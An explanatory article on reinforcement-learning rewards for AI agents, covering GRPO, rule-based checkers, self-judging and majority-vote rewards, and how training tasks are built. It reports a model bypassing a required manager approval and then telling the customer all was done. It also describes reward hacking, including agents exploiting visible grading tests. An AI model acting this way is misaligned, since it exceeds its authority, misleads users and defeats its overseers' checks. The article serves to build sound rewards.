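# Rule-based rewards and self-rewarding in the training of AI agents

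## How an agent is rewarded during training

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It uses tools such as a web search or a command line, and after each result it chooses what to do next. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a reward (a number that rates the attempt), and changes so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. For some tasks, a program called a checker can compute a rule-based reward by applying fixed rules, such as whether the tests pass or the answer matches the expected one. For other tasks, nobody knows how to write a checker, and one possible substitute is a self-reward, a score that the model gives to its own work.

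Developers train agents by trial and error mostly because they lack examples for the agents to copy. In the older method, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate finished demonstrations. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Pipelines* that this works poorly for agents because a complete record of how to write a research report, with every search and every step of reasoning, is very expensive to produce and often beyond the ability of human annotators. To give a reward, a person or program only has to recognise a good result, not show how to reach it. The model can also find methods that no demonstrator would have used.

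### Policies, actions and trajectories

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It is a rule for choosing the next action or word given everything so far. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides a policy's outputs into ordinary text, which does not change the outside world, and structured actions, which call a tool or change something in the environment. After an action, the policy receives an observation, such as search results or an error message, which usually reveals only part of the environment's state. A trajectory is one complete attempt, including all its actions, tool results and final output.

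The research agent in *DR Tulu* (2025) is a simple example. At each step, the policy either thinks, calls a tool, cites a source or answers. If it calls a tool, the surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text the policy reads next. This repeats until the policy answers, and the reward is based on that final answer.

Earlier chatbot training had no such loop, only one prompt, one response and one score. For an agent, Zhang and colleagues define training as maximising the expected sum of rewards over all the steps of a trajectory, with a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. This allows a reward at every step, but many developers give one only at the end. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a web-design agent that gets an instruction, a code repository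 and a budget of 20 turns. The agent cannot see the grader and receives a single reward for the whole episode. The stated reason is that a single final reward is the hardest kind to exploit. However, it does not show which of the turns earned it.

### One training step

Most current training on checkable tasks uses an algorithm named group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A step begins with a batch of tasks. The policy attempts each task several times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the attempts differ. A scorer then gives every attempt a reward r, and the trainer converts it into a group-relative advantage:

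A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for attempts at the same task. The update makes the words and actions of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Then the next batch begins. In the main training run described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later report from the company, each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts in total, and one of the models went through 10,400 such steps.

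Subtracting the mean compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If the policy always solves a task, a reward of 1 carries no information about what to change, and the formula gives it an advantage of zero. Earlier algorithms compared the reward with a prediction from a second neural network, which was typically about as large as the policy. Using the group average removes the need for that network, and DeepSeek's main argument for it was the saving in memory and computation.

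When the reward comes only at the end, every word in an attempt receives the same advantage, including the words of a bad step in an attempt that happened to succeed. Agent trainers leave tool outputs out of the calculation because the policy did not write them. To keep any single update from changing the policy too much, clipping limits how much the update can gain by shifting the probability of a given word, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself.

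Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when right attempts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the strength of the training update depends on how many attempts in the group succeed. If k of G attempts are right, the update points from the wrong attempts towards the right ones with a strength of √(k(G − k)) / G, which is also the standard deviation of the rewards. The strength peaks when half the attempts succeed and falls to zero when all succeed or all fail, because then there is nothing to compare. Using 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for one small model, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of the problems would yield no signal with eight attempts each.

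Dividing by the standard deviation is the contested part of the formula. One success in eight attempts earns an advantage of about +2.65, while each of four successes in eight earns +1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, drops the division for that reason. Bay and Yearick are less critical. They argue that the extra weight can help the policy learn to solve hard problems, so the choice depends on the developer's goals.

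Neither version has a term for whether the rewards are accurate. The algorithm takes a list of rewards and pushes the policy towards the behavior that received high ones.

### Where the score comes from

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, separates human feedback from automated feedback. Automated feedback can come from the model's own critiques, other trained models, predefined rules, stores of knowledge, or tools such as compilers. For training agents, these sources can be grouped into four types of scorer.

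A checker is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether a result is correct. In DeepSeek-R1's training on mathematics, the policy had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. A second rule, with equal weight, rewarded the policy for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Checkers can also give partial credit. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, describes rewards that measure the overlap of words between an answer and the reference. It finds that such rules suit short, well-defined answers but work poorly for open-ended questions. Training on rule-based rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, says that using a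 program instead of a neural network to judge results made all its training projects possible.

The second scorer is a reward model trained on human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network then learns to score answers so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The network can then score any new attempt without a person, but its scores only approximate people's judgments. Sometimes a model makes the initial comparisons instead of people. For DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness scores, DeepSeek used another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. The model compared each pair of answers four times, with their order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs on which the gap was clear.

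An external judge is a different language model that reads the attempt and grades it according to written instructions, often a list of criteria called a rubric. Developers commonly reserve it for tasks that a checker cannot grade. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this approach to a tool-using agent. A program compares the attempt with a reference tool call and answer where these exist and remain valid. Elsewhere, a language model judges the attempt, using the reference data as a guide. The judge's grades can vary from one run to the next, and the project had not yet compared them systematically with human grades.

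Last, the policy can score itself. The developer can use it as a self-judge by prompting the policy, or a copy of it, to grade the policy's attempts. Or the trainer can compute an intrinsic reward from the policy's confidence or from how much its attempts agree with one another, without an explicit verdict.

Papers often use "LLM-as-a-judge" for both external judges and self-judges, since each is a language model reading text. They differ in whose mistakes affect the reward. An external judge has blind spots too, and may well share some with the policy, but it need not share all of them, and a fixed external judge does not change when the policy does. A self-judge grades with the same learned information that produced the attempt, so if the policy has learned something false, it will probably rely on it both when answering and when grading.

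In *StraTA* (2026), a training method for agents, the policy marks the problematic steps in its own trajectories. These marks are used to compute a small auxiliary reward, which is added to the outcome reward. A separate model, GPT-5.5, graded the marks but had no part in the reward. According to its grades, the accuracy of the self-judgments rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. This is encouraging for self-judging, although the accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.5's own judgment.

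### Eight attempts at one question

Suppose a policy attempts a question eight times. Two attempts reach the right answer, five share one wrong answer, and one gives another wrong answer. A checker that has the right answer to compare against gives the two right attempts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

When a majority vote, the simplest intrinsic reward, replaces the checker, an attempt gets 1 if its answer is the most common in the group and 0 otherwise. The five attempts with the shared wrong answer now get 1. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48.

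| Attempts | Reward from checker | Advantage | Reward from majority vote | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the right answer | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.29 |
| Five with the shared wrong answer | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.77 |
| One with another wrong answer | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.29 |

With the same attempts and the same algorithm, the checker and the vote push the policy in opposite directions. The checker moves it towards the right answer, which it already finds a quarter of the time. The vote moves it away from that answer and towards its most common mistake, so the mistake will probably win by more on the next pass. The update is also slightly stronger under the vote, at 0.48 by Bay and Yearick's formula compared with 0.43 under the checker, because the vote happens to split the group more evenly.

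Voting can still be useful. If the five matching attempts had been right, the vote would have produced exactly the same rewards as the checker, without anyone knowing the answer. On a single question, then, the vote's value depends on whether the policy's most common answer is correct, which a developer without a checker cannot look up.

### How DeepSeek divided its tasks

DeepSeek used two kinds of reward to train DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. A rule-based system scored responses to questions that rules could validate. These were mathematics problems with a definite result in a set format, and programming problems where a compiler could run the code against test cases. A reward model, which is a neural network that DeepSeek trained from an earlier checkpoint of V3 itself, scored everything else. If a question had a reference answer in free wording, the reward model checked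 whether the response matched it. If there was no reference answer, as in creative writing, it rated the response using only the question.

DeepSeek used rules wherever it could for reliability, since a policy has a hard time manipulating a fixed rule. The concern is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward without doing the intended task. A reward model is a network that has learned what good answers tend to look like, so training against it for thousands of steps amounts to searching for text that merely looks like a good answer. DeepSeek tried to reduce this risk by training its reward model on data that included both each score and the reasoning behind it.

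A month later, the company refused to use neural reward models on reasoning tasks for DeepSeek-R1, because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training and retraining them took substantial resources. It still needed them for helpfulness and safety, where it had no rule to apply. In a final stage of 1,700 steps, it used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400, because longer exposure risked more hacking.

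V3's training also included a modest form of self-judging. On open-ended questions, the model voted on the quality of answers, guided by written principles, and DeepSeek used the result as a reward. With *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this became the main method for tasks that are hard to verify, while rules and test cases still score the easy-to-verify ones. For the hard-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model that outputs only a number, along with most of the human annotation it needs. The policy now grades trajectories against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to grade as well as to answer. DeepSeek considers the resulting scores highly robust because it believes the model's reasoning ability carries over into its judging.

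Rule-based rewards have hardly changed since 2024. For tasks where no checker can be written, the reward used to come from a separate network and now comes from the policy itself. This second kind of reward matters more as agents take on work such as research reports, which, as Sang and colleagues note, people judge by qualities like insight and critical analysis.

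## How a rule-based reward for an agent task is built

An agent edits files, changes records and browses the web, so its checker has to inspect the results of those actions, whereas a mathematics problem needs only an answer key. For each task, the developer builds an environment containing a prompt, the tools the agent may use, a starting state that software can restore before every attempt, and a checker that runs at the end. In Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), the maintainers of OpenEnv, an open-source interface for such environments, advise developers to define the reward only after defining what the agent may do, what it can observe, and what counts as finished.

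### Software repair

An agent task is usually built from a bug that somebody has already fixed. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a user reports the bug as an issue, and a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change that fixes the bug and often adds tests. The task builder restores the repository to its state just before the fix and installs it in a sandbox, a container where the agent can run commands without affecting anything outside. The text of the issue becomes the prompt. The builder splits the pull request into the reference fix, which the agent never receives, and the tests, which stay out of the sandbox until scoring.

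Before any training, the builder has to find out whether the tests can tell a repaired program from a broken one. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 post from a company that provides training infrastructure, describes two validation runs that need no model. With no edits to the code, the tests must fail. With the reference fix in place, they must pass, and Prime Intellect retries failures up to ten times to separate flaky tests from broken ones. Many public tasks fail this validation because their containers no longer work, their tests depend on a network connection or their expected outputs have changed. Some tasks even count as solved when nobody has touched the code. The losses vary enormously between collections:

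| Collection of software tasks | Before validation | After validation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

During an attempt, the agent reads the issue, explores the repository and edits files. When it stops, the scoring software restores any test files the agent changed, adds the hidden tests and runs them. It then reads the results from the log, whose format differs by programming language. SWE-rebench-V2 covers 20 languages and uses about 3,600 lines of code to read their logs. The reward is 1 if the required tests pass and 0 otherwise.

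Hiding the tests matters because the agent works in the same sandbox where they will later run. The original R2E-Gym containers included the grading tests in a folder that the agent could read, and the Multi-SWE containers included the grading scripts as well. Prime Intellect removes such files until scoring because agents learn to exploit them during training. For SWE-rebench-V2, it also deleted references to GitHub issues and pull requests from the prompts.

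Builders can also start from working repositories. SWE-smith inserts bugs into them and keeps the tests that catch the bugs, which has produced 88,130 tasks in eight languages without needing a real bug report for each.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used the GitHub method on a large scale for Kimi K2, released in July 2025. According to the model's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the company collected a vast number of pull requests and issues and built environments with executable unit tests around them. The infrastructure supports more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. Training needs many sandboxes because each attempt requires its own copy of the repository, and in group-relative training the model makes several attempts at every task.

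Moonshot combined these with other verifiable tasks. It gathered competition programming problems and their judging programs, and retrieved human-written unit tests from its pre-training data to make the rewards more reliable. It also collected mathematics and science questions, logic puzzles such as Sudoku, and instructions such as length limits, where a program can check compliance. For creative writing and other subjective tasks, K2 judged its own outputs instead.

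### Tool use

When an agent handles a refund or a hotel booking, the result is in a database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced ThinkingBox, a sandbox from Microsoft and several universities that scores agents by the database records they leave. Its benchmark has 507 tasks at five fictional organisations: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm.

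At the start of an attempt, the software resets the database and opens a private session, so that changes from one attempt cannot leak into another. A language model plays the customer or employee. Its opening request is fixed, but it gives further details only if the agent asks. The agent looks up records, consults the company's policy and calls tools that change the data. When the conversation ends, the checker compares the whole database with a required final state that the builders wrote for that task. The reward is the product of all the task's checks, each of which is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails:

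V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

A single failed check makes the reward 0. The attempt fails if the final state has a wrong value, a missing record, or an extra change, such as a duplicate ticket or an edit to another customer's order. The agent can take any route to the required state, including one with mistakes that it later corrects.

The builders compare databases rather than messages because an agent can tell a user that a task is done after breaking a rule. In one task, a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a post on Microsoft's own site, reports that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller that everything was done.

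Such failures are common. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found that 81% ended normally after at least one tool call that changed data. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A grader that checked only for a finished conversation and a successful tool call would have rewarded all of these.

The database check also has gaps. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the reward does not depend on what the agent tells the customer, so an agent that makes the right change but misdescribes it still passes. On the other 30, a language model also judges the final message, for example to check that the agent did not disclose confidential information, so those rewards are only partly rule-based. The builders also excluded requests that could reasonably end in more than one way, because each task has a single required final state. This makes the reward reliable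 but leaves out some of the judgment that real customer service takes.

### Search

For a search task, the builder writes a question with a short, known answer. The agent searches for as long as its budget allows and gives a final answer, which the checker compares with the known one.

Even with numbers, the comparison takes some care. *qwen grpo r5*, an individual developer's description of a small model trained on school mathematics, describes a typical rule. The program removes currency signs, commas and trailing full stops, takes the last number in the text, and compares it with the answer key to five significant figures. An answer ending in "$1,250." would match a key of 1250, but one ending in "1,250 visitors in 2019" would fail because the program would pick out 2019. The developer added a smaller reward, with a weight of 0.2, for finishing on a clearly labelled answer line, and the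 model learned to do this almost every time within about 25 training steps.

Names and phrases are harder to match, since "the US" and "the United States of America" share few characters. For most of the search questions in Prime Intellect's collection, a language model therefore compares the answer with the key. The model is technically an external judge, not a checker, but its job is much narrower than grading a report because it only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing, and the key supplies the facts.

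Some questions require a table as the answer, and a program can give partial credit for these using the F1 score. Suppose the correct table has 20 cells and the agent fills in 15, of which 12 are right. Its precision is 12/15, or 0.8, and its recall is 12/20, or 0.6. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6), which is about 0.69. An agent can't raise this score much by guessing at every cell, because wrong entries lower its precision.

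The web also changes, so an agent may no longer be able to find the answer to a question it could answer last month. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this by giving the agent a search tool over a fixed set of 100,195 documents. In all of these tasks, the reward depends only on the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer found through careful research.

### Partial credit and step rewards

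ThinkingBox's all-or-nothing reward suits its tasks, because refunding the wrong customer deserves no partial credit. Other builders give credit for parts of a task. AfterQuery, a company that sells training data, bases 80% of the reward for its command-line tasks on the tests an attempt passes and 20% on efficiency. For office tasks, Surge AI has written Python graders that score the final state one criterion at a time.

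Partial credit helps most on hard tasks. If all eight attempts fail but one passes six of ten tests while the others pass two, a binary reward treats them as equal, while a partial reward moves the policy towards the best one. However, the policy may learn to earn only the easy points. The OpenEnv maintainers describe an environment where a model writes code to draw a pelican and a bicycle, and structural checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even when the model had not learned to draw the bird.

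When a reward includes an efficiency bonus and every attempt in a group passes, only the bonus varies, so it alone determines the advantages. The standard formula divides by the group's standard deviation, which is very small in this case, and so scales the advantages up to the usual size. The group can therefore push the policy towards shorter attempts as strongly as a group with both passes and failures pushes it towards correct ones.

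Builders must also decide whether to give the reward after a single action or at the end of the task. NVIDIA's *Two-Stage SWE RL for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking* does both in sequence. In the first stage, the model chooses a single tool call, and a program compares its arguments with those of a reference action. This needs no sandbox and runs quickly. In the second stage, the model works on a real GitHub issue from start to finish, and the reward depends on the test suite. NVIDIA presents the first stage as a low-compute warm-up for the second, which needs much more compute.

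Rewarding each step identifies exactly which action was good, but comparing actions with a reference also penalises an agent that reaches the same result by a different route. Li and colleagues therefore discarded candidate tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls. Step rewards based on a reference action seem best suited to teaching the format and basic use of tools, where there is usually one right way.

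A reward of 0 should also mean that the agent failed, not that the checker crashed. Sergio Paniego, one of the OpenEnv maintainers, trained a model to paint watercolours with code and found that timeouts and unavailable scorers were producing zeros. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are correct, but the checker times out on one of them. Seven attempts get a reward of 1 and the eighth gets a false 0, which gives it an advantage of about −2.65 and pushes the model strongly away from correct work. Paniego changed the code to return no value in these cases and left those attempts out of the group. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documentation, which covers a version of the sandbox for evaluation, also separates infrastructure failures from failed tasks.

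### Choosing tasks of middling difficulty

Even with a valid checker, a group in which all attempts pass or all fail provides no training signal because its advantages are all zero, although the developer has still paid to run every attempt.

How often this happens depends on the policy's solve rate. If the policy solves a task with probability p, and the G attempts in a group are independent, the chance of a silent group is

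p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that all attempts pass, and the second is the chance that all fail. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Solve rate | Chance of a silent group |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 8% | 51% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Builders therefore run the model on candidate tasks before training and keep the ones it solves some of the time. AfterQuery keeps tasks with a solve rate between 10% and 80%. For *Kimi K2*, Moonshot selected moderately difficult mathematics, science and logic problems, judging difficulty by how often an earlier version of the model could solve them within a set number of attempts.

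A handful of trial runs gives only a rough estimate of a task's solve rate, so Li and colleagues represent the true rate as a probability distribution. If the model solves k of n trial runs, the distribution is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), which narrows as n grows. They then put the task in whichever of five bands contains most of the distribution: too hard (below 0.08), hard (up to 0.40), medium (up to 0.60), easy (up to 0.90) or too easy. With eight trial runs, a task that the model never solves has about 76% of its distribution in the too-hard band and is dropped, while a task solved once has about 68% in the hard band and is kept. For their largest run, they kept the hard, medium and easy bands and also had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, attempt the candidates, which helps to separate tasks that are too hard for the policy from tasks that nobody can solve.

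A task's difficulty depends on its prompt as well as its checker. In Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment built by the company Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the prompt named the exact calendar identifiers, but only about 40% of the time when it described the calendars in ordinary language. A builder can therefore bring an easy task into the useful range of difficulty by rewriting its prompt, without changing the grading code.

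The selection also goes out of date as the policy improves. A task that the policy solves half of the time at the start may become silent later. The largest ThinkingBox run dealt with this by replacing silent groups with new ones during training, which keeps every update useful but requires more attempts per step.

### What database rewards did in ThinkingBox

In that run, Li and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO. After filtering, they had 187 training tasks, none of which appear in the benchmark. Each step used 18 groups of eight attempts, and the checker's 1 or 0 was the only reward. After 50 steps, they ran the trained model 20 times on each of the 507 benchmark tasks. Kundu and Milletari report the same model, number of steps and repeated-success figures on Microsoft's site. The count of tasks solved at least once comes from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training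 공개* (2026), a Korean developer community's summary of an earlier Microsoft post.

| Result on the benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

Training mostly made the model more consistent. The number of tasks it solved on every attempt almost tripled, while the number it solved at least once stayed about the same, going from 453 to 446. That drop may well be chance, since 446 lies inside the 95% confidence interval that Li and colleagues calculated for the untrained model. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft's explanation is that training concentrated the model's probability on routes that reliably work. This fits how Microsoft chose the tasks, because a policy can only learn from a binary reward on tasks that it already solves sometimes.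 On the hotel task, the trained model left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts, and in 19 of them every record was as required.

The improvement also varied by area. Success rose by 14.5 percentage points on the bank's tasks but by only 3.9 on the retailer's, where the model's success rate had started highest. The overall success rate of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 5.65% to 13.33%. Most of that gain came from retail, the only area where it had often succeeded before training.

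The trained 27-billion-parameter model had a higher average success rate than OpenAI's much more capable GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 58.31% of attempts. But GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks in all 20 attempts, more than twice as many as the trained model. The number of tasks solved every time is probably more important to a company that wants an agent to handle refunds.

The experiment is good evidence that database checks can serve as training rewards, but it is less certain how far the learned behaviour carries over. Microsoft described the benchmark in its post as outside the training distribution, but PyTorchKR points out that in the notes in its code repository, Microsoft claims only transfer to unseen tasks in the same kinds of work. Microsoft did not release the 187 training tasks, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much the benchmark differs from them. All three training runs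 in the paper used the checker's verdict, so they don't show how a language model's grades would have performed on the same tasks.

### Supply and cost

In July 2026, Prime Intellect released a single interface to 23 collections with more than 365,000 tasks in total. About 198,000 are software tasks in over 20 programming languages, 28,600 are command-line tasks and 137,600 are search questions. The company also hosts about 135,000 prebuilt container images, so developers do not have to build each sandbox themselves.

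The number of usable tasks is lower. For example, the software total includes all 32,079 raw tasks from SWE-rebench-V2, but only 6,275 passed filtering and validation. Some of the collections are benchmarks for testing agents rather than training them, and Prime Intellect had not yet validated every dataset. Even so, the supply of public tasks no longer looks like the main constraint for software repair, where builders can extract tasks automatically from years of public work on GitHub.

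Business tasks have no such archive and take far more manual work to build. For ThinkingBox's hotel group alone, the builders set up eight backend systems and 38 tools and wrote a 3,684-word policy. Reviewers then inspected each of the 507 benchmark tasks. This work may explain why such collections contain hundreds or a few thousand tasks instead of hundreds of thousands.

A single training run uses a moderate amount of computing by the standards of AI companies. Prime Intellect trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on the Scale-SWE tasks in two days with six nodes of H200 chips, or about 2,300 chip-hours at the usual eight chips per node. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* describes a project with NVIDIA that used 2,500 verified business tasks and about 11 hours on 128 of the newer GB200 chips, or roughly 1,400 chip-hours. The model's score on a workflow automation test rose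 from 34.0% to 57.7%. The chip-hour figures leave out the work of building and validating the tasks.

Prime Intellect has an interest in keeping the supply of training environments open. It has argued that the trend towards private environments makes it harder for open-source projects to build competitive models, as reported in The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*. The company offered outside developers cash bounties for environments it still lacked. These included long tasks that involve many files, and assessments of code quality and creative writing, which have no test suite or answer key to start from.

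## Why a reward that does not depend on the model trains better

A developer who wants a checker has to build an environment, write tests and validate both, while a vote among the policy's own attempts takes almost no extra work. The main argument for building a checker anyway is that its errors do not depend on how often the policy gives an answer. A program that compares an answer with a key returns the same result whether the policy gives that answer once in eight attempts or every time. Giving an answer more often therefore raises the policy's score from the checker only if the answer is right, whereas it raises the score from a vote either way.

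In the earlier example, two of the eight attempts are right and five share one mistake. If training makes all eight give that wrong answer, the average reward from the vote rises from 0.625 to 1, while the average reward from the checker falls from 0.25 to 0. A developer who watched only the vote would think the run was going well.

The argument holds even if the checker makes some mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with noisy checkers, uses a quantity J, the share of right attempts that earn the reward minus the share of wrong attempts that earn it. If J is positive, the checker's errors mostly slow training down. If J is zero, more training leaves the policy where it was, and if J is negative, more training makes it worse. A checker that misjudges a random tenth of all attempts has a J of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on every question. A majority vote has a J of 1 on questions where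 the policy's most common answer is right and a negative J on all other questions. In the example, its J is 0 − 5/6, or about −0.83.

Results from training runs are consistent with this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) followed policies trained on programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs, and found that the share of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat or fell during training. In contrast, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, describes a majority-vote run in which reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 over about 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising.

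A policy can still hack a checker that does not depend on the policy's beliefs. If the checker wrongly accepts every answer with a certain feature, the policy can learn to produce that feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports experiments with planted faults of this kind. When the word "python" was enough to earn the reward, the policy's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The argument for checkers therefore holds best for errors that the policy cannot trigger at will. A vote is open to the same kind of hacking because it rewards agreement among attempts, which any policy can learn to produce.

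### Measuring the errors of a self-reward

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument by separating three faults that a self-reward can have. For each of the G attempts at a question, let r be the reward the trainer uses, r* the correct reward, and r̃ the reward the policy would assign by its own rule, such as a vote among its attempts.

The first fault is noise, the average distance between the reward and the correct one:

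noise = (1/G) Σ |r − r*|

In the example, the vote gives the correct reward only to the attempt with a different wrong answer, so the noise is 7/8, or 0.875.

A frequency-based reward is softer than the vote. It gives each attempt a reward equal to the share of the group that gave the same answer, which is 0.25 for the two right attempts, 0.625 for the five and 0.125 for the last. The errors add up to 2 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.625 + 0.125 = 4.75, and dividing by eight gives a noise of about 0.59. However, the common mistake still gets the highest reward and the right answer still gets less than the group's mean of 0.47, so the update pushes the policy in the same wrong direction as before. The softer reward is also noisier than the vote on questions that the policy gets right. If the five matching attempts had been correct, the vote would have had no noise and the frequency-based reward about 0.31.

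Coupling measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own verdict:

coupling = 1 − (1/G) Σ |r − r̃|

When a single policy votes on its own attempts, r and r̃ are identical and the coupling is 1. Measured against the vote, a perfect checker has a coupling of 0.125 in the example and 1 on any question where the majority is right. Tan and colleagues therefore report coupling separately for questions where the majority is right and questions where it is wrong. A good reward matches the policy's vote when the majority is right and differs from it when the majority is wrong.

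The third measure is the skew between over-reward and under-reward. Let U be the average amount by which attempts get too little reward, O the average amount by which they get too much, and p the share of attempts that are right:

skew = U/O − p/(1 − p)

The second term is the ratio to expect if errors affected right and wrong attempts equally often. A negative skew means that the reward tends to over-reward. In the example, the vote's skew is 0.25/0.625 − 0.25/0.75, or about +0.07, which is close to balanced because there were three times as many wrong attempts as right ones to misjudge. The tendency to over-reward appears over many questions. Suppose a policy has become completely consistent, always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The vote never under-rewards a right attempt and always over-rewards a wrong one, so the skew over the whole set is 0 − 1 = −1.

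### Injecting one fault at a time

Tan and colleagues generated 375,000 arithmetic problems for a controlled experiment, so that the answers were known and no model could have memorised them. Each problem had one to three operations on whole numbers of two to six digits. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and altered the correct rewards in three ways. They flipped some at random to set the noise, flipped the rewards for right and wrong attempts at different rates to set the skew, and tied rewards to the model's current predictions to set the coupling.

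Noise slowed training and lowered the accuracy it reached, and at high levels training collapsed. At equal noise levels, errors that depended on the policy did substantially more damage than errors that did not. This comparison is the most direct support for the independence argument because it separates the effect of dependence from the effect of inaccuracy. A likely reason for the difference is that random errors affect different answers each time and partly cancel out, while errors tied to the policy repeatedly affect the same wrong answer, and every update makes that answer more common in the next vote.

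Stronger coupling strengthened the correct updates on questions where the majority was right, which made the policy more accurate, but it strengthened the wrong updates where the majority was wrong. This is why self-rewarding tends to look best on tasks the model can nearly do already.

Over-reward did more harm than under-reward at the same level of noise. When a right attempt goes unrewarded, the push towards the right answer weakens, but other right attempts can still supply it. When a wrong attempt is rewarded, training makes that wrong answer more likely, and the higher group mean also shrinks the advantage of the right attempts. *Rate or Fate?* found the same on programming tasks, although the gap was small. At a J of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were under-rewards and 14.6 when most were over-rewards, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

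A second test came closer to practice. Tan and colleagues trained the small model on its own majority vote and used the known answers to repair some of the vote's errors along the way:

| Errors repaired during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

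Repairing under a third of the over-rewards helped as much as repairing every under-reward. This is partly because a wrong vote over-rewards at least as many attempts as it under-rewards, but the example of eight attempts shows a more basic reason. Repairing every under-reward gives 1 to both the two right attempts and the five that share a mistake, so the update strengthens the right answer and the mistake equally. Repairing every over-reward instead gives all eight attempts 0, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

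The run that reached 96.0% was therefore training only on questions where the policy's majority answer was already right. On this task, a self-reward that skipped the questions where that answer was wrong would work about as well as a checker, but the policy's own attempts do not show which questions to skip.

### Pooling the votes of several policies

Tan and colleagues tried to get part of the benefit of an independent reward without reference answers, by having several policies vote. The policies start as copies of one model, but each trains on its own portion of the questions and makes its own random attempts, so they diverge and no longer make all the same mistakes.

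In the default setup, two policies make eight attempts each. The trainer averages their answer shares to find a joint majority. It then blends two rewards for each attempt, where α is the ensemble's confidence in its majority answer:

r = α × (1 if the answer matches the joint majority, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (average share of attempts with that answer)

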